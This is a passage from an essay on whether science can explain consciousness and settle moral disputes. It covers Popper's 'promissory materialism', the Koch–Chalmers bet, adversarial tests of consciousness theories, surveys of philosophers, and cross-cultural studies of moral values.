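Progress on consciousness itself could show whether science will explain it, but curing more diseases can't. In 1977 the philosopher Karl Popper complained that materialists had no such progress to report and were offering a promise instead. He called their view "promissory materialism" in *Materialism Criticized*, a chapter of a book he wrote with the neurophysiologist John Eccles.

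Popper was attacking a promise made by materialists who conceded that they couldn't yet show experiences to be brain processes. They expected the vocabulary of brain research to spread until people stopped talking about pains and beliefs, much as they had stopped talking about witches except as a figure of speech. Popper answered that nobody could abolish elephants by ceasing to talk about them. He also objected that these materialists hadn't looked at what brain researchers were finding, so the physicalist was offering "a cheque drawn against his future prospects".

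Writers now use "promissory materialism" for the view of anyone who can't explain consciousness in physical terms but is confident that somebody will. Popper's complaint is weaker against these people, because the past success of physical science gives some reason to trust their prediction. But they also need to say when the explanation will come and what it will explain. Pigliucci gives no date, so no delay could show that he was wrong. It also matters what gets explained, because a complete list of which brain processes go with which experiences would tell us much less than an account of why those processes come with any experience at all.

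### The bet between Koch and Chalmers

At a conference in Bremen in June 1998, Christof Koch, who worked with Crick on the theory about neural oscillations, bet Chalmers a case of wine that within 25 years someone would find a specific signature of consciousness in the brain. Both men later forgot the exact terms. The journalist Per Snaprud, who had interviewed Chalmers the day after the bet, describes in New Scientist (2018) finding the terms on an old cassette. The signature had to be a small set of neurons with a short list of intrinsic properties, probably fewer than ten, such as a pattern of firing.

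By 2018 Koch had turned to a quite different candidate, a "hot zone" at the back of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. He argued that the wiring of the neurons there counted as an intrinsic property. Chalmers replied that wiring belongs to a network, not to particular neurons.

Koch conceded the bet at New York University in June 2023. According to Scientific American's *A 25-Year-Old Bet about Consciousness Has Finally Been Settled*, he needed "clear" evidence of a neural signature of consciousness to win. Chalmers said, "It's clear that things are not clear," and Koch agreed. Koch then bet that researchers would have clear evidence by 2048. Chalmers accepted and said he hoped to lose.

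The outcome of this bet is little evidence about the hard problem, despite its appeal to pessimists, because Koch had bet only on finding a correlate. He and Crick had deliberately put aside the question of what causes consciousness, and Chalmers told New Scientist that "there is a difference between finding a correlate and finding an explanation". The hard problem would have been no closer to a solution if Koch had won. The bet does show that a leading researcher badly misjudged the part of the subject he thought was tractable. That is a reason to distrust confident timetables, including Chalmers's guess that a full theory will take 100 or 200 years.

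### A test of two theories

On the evening Koch paid up, researchers also presented the first results of a test of the two best-known theories of consciousness. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, especially through the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness is a network's power to influence itself. Its supporters, including Koch, measure this power by a quantity called phi, which they think is probably highest at the back of the cortex.

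Supporters of a theory of consciousness usually test it with their own methods and find that it passes. To prevent this, supporters of two rival theories agreed on the experiment, the predictions and the criteria for failure before anyone collected data for *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025). Researchers who favoured neither theory then ran the experiment.

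They showed 256 people pictures of faces and objects, letters, and meaningless symbols that looked like letters. Each image stayed on the screen for half a second, one second or a second and a half, and the participants watched for a few particular targets. The team used three methods because each has a different weakness:

- Functional MRI, with 120 people, tracks blood flow. It shows where activity happens but is slow.
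- Magnetoencephalography, with 102 people, picks up the brain's magnetic fields. It is fast but less exact about location.
- Electrodes inside the skull, with 34 epilepsy patients, are both fast and exact, but they cover only the places where surgeons put them for medical reasons.

Each theory made three predictions, and neither theory passed on all of them.

| What the researchers looked for | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory |
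|---|---|---|
| Where the brain holds what a person sees | Predicted that the back of the cortex would be enough. It was, and adding prefrontal data didn't help. | Predicted that the prefrontal cortex would hold it too. It distinguished faces from objects, but showed almost nothing about which way a face was turned and nothing about which face or object it was. |
| How the brain keeps the experience going | Predicted activity at the back for as long as the image lasted. This passed, with 25 of 657 electrodes tracking the duration, but information about a face's direction faded after half a second. | Predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when the image appeared and another when it vanished. None of 655 electrodes showed both as predicted. |
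| Which areas work in step | Predicted lasting synchrony among areas at the back. The synchrony was brief. | Predicted brief synchrony between visual areas and the prefrontal cortex. The agreed measure didn't support this, though a later exploratory one did. |

Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winning theory. They consider the missing synchrony the most direct challenge to integrated information theory, and the missing second burst the most serious one for global workspace theory. The missing burst is hard to blame on the method, which did find bursts in visual areas at the end of an image. The missing synchrony is easier to attribute to limited data, since only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that the prediction was about.

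The study was very good science, and it taught researchers something about both theories that neither camp would have found alone. But it tested only where and when certain brain activity occurs. The team accepts that the mathematical core of either theory is difficult to test directly, so a supporter can keep the core and move the theory to a different part of the brain. Even if all of a theory's predictions had been confirmed, it would still have been an open question whether the theory explains experience. The philosopher Ned Block, for example, doubts that global workspace theory does. He thinks it may explain only when information is available for reasoning and speech.

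### The pseudoscience dispute

In September 2023 more than 100 academics signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. They thought news reports had presented the theory as leading and well tested. The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau and his colleagues argued that the experiment had not tested the theory's fundamental claims, and that the theory implies that even plants might be slightly conscious (New York Times, 2025). They wrote of "a duty to protect the public from scientific misinformation".

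The critics made their case at greater length in *Nature Neuroscience* in March 2025. Giulio Tononi, who invented the theory, and his co-workers replied that the letter "had much fervor and little fact". *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*, by Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues, also blames the attack on a crisis in the rival approach, which explains consciousness by what the brain computes. Tononi's group instead starts from experience and asks what a physical system must be like to have it.

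The critics are right that nobody has tested the theory's core, but the same is true of global workspace theory. Strange consequences don't make a theory pseudoscience either, since quantum mechanics has plenty. The difficulty is that physicists could check the strange consequences of quantum mechanics, while nobody knows how to check whether a plant is slightly conscious. Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025), in *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, try to draw constructive lessons from the dispute. One lesson is that the two camps disagree about what they are supposed to explain, whereas Driesch and his opponents agreed on that because they could all see what a sea urchin embryo did.

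### Where the field stood in 2026

Researchers were no closer to agreement three years after the bet. In *A survey of views about infant consciousness*, Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers (2026) polled 247 scientists, philosophers and others at two conferences in 2025, one of them the field's main annual meeting. Respondents could name several theories as the most promising.

| Theory | Share who found it promising |
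|---|---|
| Global workspace | 39% |
| Biological theories | 33% |
| Integrated information | 26% |
| Predictive processing | 26% |
| Panpsychist | 15% |
| Illusionist | 14% |
| Dualist | 7% |

About one in five of the people invited took part, so the exact figures don't mean much, but another answer shows that even people who study consciousness trust the correlations more than the theories. When Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers asked what provides the best guide to whether infants are conscious, about 60 per cent chose behaviour and about 60 per cent chose brain activity, but only 30 per cent chose theories of consciousness.

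Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen, two senior researchers, went further in *Neuron* in October 2026, arguing that grand theories of consciousness had not proved useful. Highfield (2026), in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*, reports that their working title was "All Theories of Consciousness Are Bullshit". ScienceAlert reports that a 2022 review covered 22 theories based on the biology of the brain, and that a broader count in 2024 reached more than 200.

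Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, plan to compare the same two theories in monkeys and mice, where they can record from individual neurons. Another team will test whether space looks distorted around the eye's blind spot, as integrated information theory predicts. These experiments may well eliminate some theories of where and when consciousness occurs. But according to *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation* (2026), experiments rarely settle disputes between theories that disagree about what consciousness *is*, not just about what it does.

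### What neuroscientists can now do

Researchers disagree about theories of consciousness, but they have made some real advances. In 2006 Owen's team asked a woman in a vegetative state, who gave no sign of awareness, to imagine playing tennis. Her brain activity looked like that of healthy volunteers imagining the same thing. In 2024 Yelena Bodien and colleagues reported similar tests on 241 brain-injured patients who didn't visibly respond to spoken commands, and 60 of them showed brain activity that followed the instructions.

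Other researchers send a magnetic pulse into the brain and measure how complex the response is. The response is simple in deep sleep and under many anaesthetics, and complex when people are awake or dreaming. Silvia Casarotto and colleagues (2016) used 150 people who could say whether they had been conscious to set a threshold that classified all of them correctly. The threshold then detected consciousness in 36 of 38 patients with only minimal signs of awareness. Tononi's ideas about integrated information inspired this test, so a theory can be useful even if its central claim is wrong.

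Doctors can use both methods to decide how to treat people who can't speak. That is a success by any ordinary standard, and it is the one Chalmers predicted. For both methods, researchers first find out what happens in the brains of people who can report their experiences, then look for the same thing in people who can't. Neither method shows why a complex response comes with experience. The July 2026 review *Consciousness in the Brain* similarly concludes that none of the theories yet gives a complete explanation. Some address felt experience, while others address memory or the ability to report.

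### One set of data and several philosophies

Suppose neuroscientists find a pattern of brain activity that is present whenever anyone is in pain and absent whenever they aren't. Physicalists would say the pattern *is* the pain, while naturalistic dualists would say a basic law links the pattern to the pain. Panpsychists such as Goff would say the pattern is how the pain appears to instruments from outside. Idealists, who think reality is fundamentally mental, would say the brain is how a mind appears to other minds.

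The four views predict the same brain scans, reports and effects of painkillers. They differ over what would happen in situations nobody can create, such as a world with the same brains but different basic laws.

Popper made this point against Smart's favourite comparison, lightning. People noticed that electric sparks looked like miniature lightning, and then Benjamin Franklin's experiments strongly supported the idea that lightning is electrical. Popper could find no experiment that would similarly distinguish mind-brain identity from mere correlation, or from his own view that mind and brain affect each other. He was right about mere correlation but wrong about his own view, since a mind that moves neurons should leave some trace in what neurons do. Physicalists can still appeal to simplicity, as Smart did, but how much it counts depends on the arguments of Nagel and Jackson, not on brain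 scans.

Chen and Yoshimi (2023), in *The metaphysical neutrality of cognitive science*, find one way in which data could favor some metaphysical views of consciousness over others. The evidence so far suggests that the brain can change while experience stays the same, but not the reverse, so brain states seem to determine experiences. If they do so completely, that fits physicalism and idealism best. If the same brain state only made certain experiences likely, that would fit dualism better, because two separate things need not be linked so tightly. But as far as anyone can tell, no brain is ever in exactly the same state twice, and every instrument makes errors, so researchers would struggle to show that the link was only probabilistic. Dualists such as Chalmers could also accept strict laws linking brain states to experiences. The data would therefore favor one view over another only slightly,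 as Chen and Yoshimi accept.

### What people value in 60 societies

Research on what people value has fewer of these problems, because nobody doubts what a moral belief does. In one of the best-known studies, *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse started from the theory that morality is a set of solutions to problems of co-operation. From this they predicted that people everywhere would approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting others' property.

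"Is It Good to Cooperate?", a 2019 paper, examined how people judge seven kinds of cooperative behavior, such as helping kin and returning favors. It drew on more than 600 ethnographic sources on 60 societies chosen to represent the world's cultures. In 962 cases a source showed whether people thought one of the seven behaviors good or bad, and in 961 of them people thought it good. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who could admire a man for stealing openly because it showed that he feared nobody.

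This is striking, but the figure of 99.9 per cent is easy to misread. The researchers found most of the seven values in most societies, not all seven in every society. They also looked only for values their theory predicted, so they could not have found a universal value of some other kind, such as purity. And societies that agree people should help their group may still disagree about who belongs to it, or about what to do when loyalty conflicts with fairness.

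In *Moral universals* (2024), Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry extended the work to another 196 societies. They made a dictionary of words associated with each value and had a computer count them in accounts of those societies. Most of the values again appeared in most societies, in every region, with small differences between regions and between ways of getting food. Counting words is cruder than reading, but the computer's results matched the earlier hand-coding reasonably well. Curry worked on both studies, so independent replication would still be useful.

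Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) studied how people apply such values by asking 70,000 people in 42 countries about a runaway trolley that is about to kill five workers. About 81 per cent approved of diverting it onto a track where it would kill one person, but only 51 per cent approved of pushing a large man off a bridge to stop it. More people approved of diverting the trolley than of pushing the man in every country, though the size of the gap varied.

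### Whether such findings have settled a moral dispute

The trolley cases are a good test because philosophers have argued about them for decades and psychologists have studied them intensively. Consequentialists think people should do whatever has the best results, so they tend to approve of pushing the man. Their opponents think using someone this way is wrong even to save more lives.

The psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues (2009) found that 31 per cent of people approved when the killer had to push the man by hand, compared with 63 per cent when the killer could drop him through a trapdoor by pressing a distant switch. Greene argues that whether the killer uses their own muscles can't matter morally, so we should give less weight to the horror we feel at pushing. He thinks this helps the case for consequentialism.

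Greene's experiment gives people a reason to re-examine their reactions, and some may come to trust their horror at pushing less. But the philosopher Selim Berker (2009) pointed out that the premise about muscles is itself a moral judgement, which did not come from any experiment. More than a third of people also still opposed the killing when no push was involved. Philosophers have not come to agree either. In the PhilPapers survey of 2020, about 31 per cent accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, 32 per cent towards the view that some acts are wrong whatever their results, and 37 per cent towards an ethics based on virtues.

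The evidence from the 60 societies doesn't settle much about which values are right either. People nearly everywhere approve of deferring to superiors, but someone who thinks they defer too much can accept that finding.

Scientific findings can settle moral disputes when both sides already share the relevant value. Until the late 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborn babies with very little anaesthesia, partly because they feared the drugs and partly because many doubted that babies felt much pain. In 1987, Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues published a randomised trial of sixteen premature babies. Those given a strong painkiller during heart surgery had much smaller stress responses and fewer complications afterwards. Doctors changed their practice within a few years. They needed no philosophical argument to do so, because they already agreed that a baby's pain mattered. I know of no case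 in which a finding settled a dispute between people who disagreed about what matters.

### What philosophers believe

David Bourget and Chalmers invited philosophers who publish in English to take the PhilPapers survey, and 1,785 of them, about 23 per cent, responded. The figures below combine people who accept a view with people who lean towards it. The remaining respondents gave other answers, such as that the question is unclear.

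| Question | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Is the mind physical? | Physicalism, 52% | Non-physicalism, 32% |
| Is there a hard problem of consciousness? | Yes, 62% | No, 30% |
| Are there moral facts? | Moral realism, 62% | Anti-realism, 26% |

Many physicalists must therefore accept that there is a hard problem, and presumably think that it has a physical answer or that it concerns our understanding rather than the world. Most philosophers also accept that there are moral facts, so only a minority of them expect science to explain morality away. Moral realists disagree about whether moral facts are natural facts, as Railton thinks they are.

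Stoljar warned that intellectual culture is overwhelmingly physicalist. That may be true of scientists and the wider public, but a third of philosophers reject physicalism. In the 2009 survey, which covered a smaller group of mostly elite departments, 57 per cent were physicalists and 56 per cent moral realists. The differences from the 2020 survey may only reflect who was asked. Eleven years of rapid progress in neuroscience did not produce a rush towards physicalism, which is what we would expect if the findings fit several views equally well.

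Majority opinion among philosophers is weak evidence for which view is right. Philosophers have no special way of detecting moral facts or felt qualities, and people who doubt that there is a problem of consciousness are less likely to spend their careers on it. The surveys are better evidence that these questions are still open, whereas biologists no longer debate whether vital forces exist.

### What a long delay shows

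Pessimists think the lack of progress on the hard problem is evidence for their view. *Life and experience as irreducible dimensions of nature*, a July 2026 essay, argues that thirty years of serious effort have explained how the brain handles information but not why experience accompanies it, and that explaining the latter is "a structural impossibility".

Thirty years without a solution is only limited evidence that science will never find one. Suppose we begin by thinking it equally likely that science will solve the problem within 150 years and that it never will. If a solution is equally likely to arrive in any of those years, the chance of seeing none in the first thirty is 0.8. If there will never be one, the chance is 1. The probability that science will succeed therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.8 ÷ 1.8, or about 0.44. The delay matters much more for someone who expected any solution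 to arrive within forty years, whose probability would fall from 0.5 to 0.2.

Long delays have also preceded great successes, such as the explanation of the dark lines in sunlight. By 1860 Kirchhoff and Bunsen could match the lines to elements, but they could not explain why each element had its own set. In 1885 a Swiss schoolteacher, Johann Balmer, found a formula that gave the wavelengths of hydrogen's visible lines, but nobody could explain why it worked. Niels Bohr did so in 1913 with a new theory of the atom, and a full account came only with the quantum mechanics of the 1920s. For more than half a century, physicists had excellent correlations and no explanation. Optimists can reasonably say that neuroscience is now at a stage somewhere between Kirchhoff's work and Balmer's.

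The comparison is encouraging, though not especially for physicalists, because physicists explained the lines by adding new basic laws. Bohr's theory implied that some lines astronomers had attributed to hydrogen really came from helium, and experimenters soon confirmed this. A theory of why brain processes come with experience would need a similarly testable consequence that its rivals don't share, and so far nobody has found one. This seems to me a better reason for pessimism than how long the problem has gone unsolved, although a new idea could quickly remove it.

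In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argued that very few people had made non-religious ethics their life's work, so it was much too early to conclude that they would never agree. He may be right, but he was hoping for progress through moral argument. A scientific equivalent of Balmer's formula would be a partial result about what is valuable, established by experiment and accepted by people with different values. Anthropologists and psychologists have produced no such result, and it is hard to say what experiment they should try next.
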